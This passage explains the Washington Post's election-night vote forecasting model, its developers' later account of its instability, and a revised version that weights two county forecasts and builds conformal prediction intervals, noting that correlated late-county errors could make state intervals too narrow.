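The Post ran the software privately on every US election from November 2019 before publishing it a year later. In Innovation Leader's *How the Washington Post created tools to cover elections in 2020*, Bowers said of election night that "it totally worked". This is the judgement of the team that built the tool, not a measurement of coverage. Results from one night can't measure coverage well anyway, because a mistake about late mail ballots would affect many states at once.

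The model's developers, Cherian, Bronner and Candès, later called it unstable in *Election modeling in 2024* and reported that the distribution of its prediction errors changes from one election to the next. Their new version combines two forecasts for each county. One uses demographics and the previous result, and the other extrapolates from the votes counted so far, correcting for how each state's early counts have differed from its final ones. The more accurate forecast gets more weight. If the two forecasts' errors have standard deviations of 4 and 2 points, the weights are 20% and 80%.

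The new model builds its intervals by using a conformal method to estimate the whole distribution of each county's error, separately for groups of counties whose errors have differed in size in the past. It then simulates the election many times, refits the forecasts each time, and takes the state's interval from the simulated errors, aiming for approximately 90% coverage. The counties' errors no longer need to have the same distribution, but the method assumes they would be independent once the model had been fitted to all the results. If late-reporting counties share a swing that the model's inputs don't capture, their errors will be related and the state intervals will probably be too narrow.
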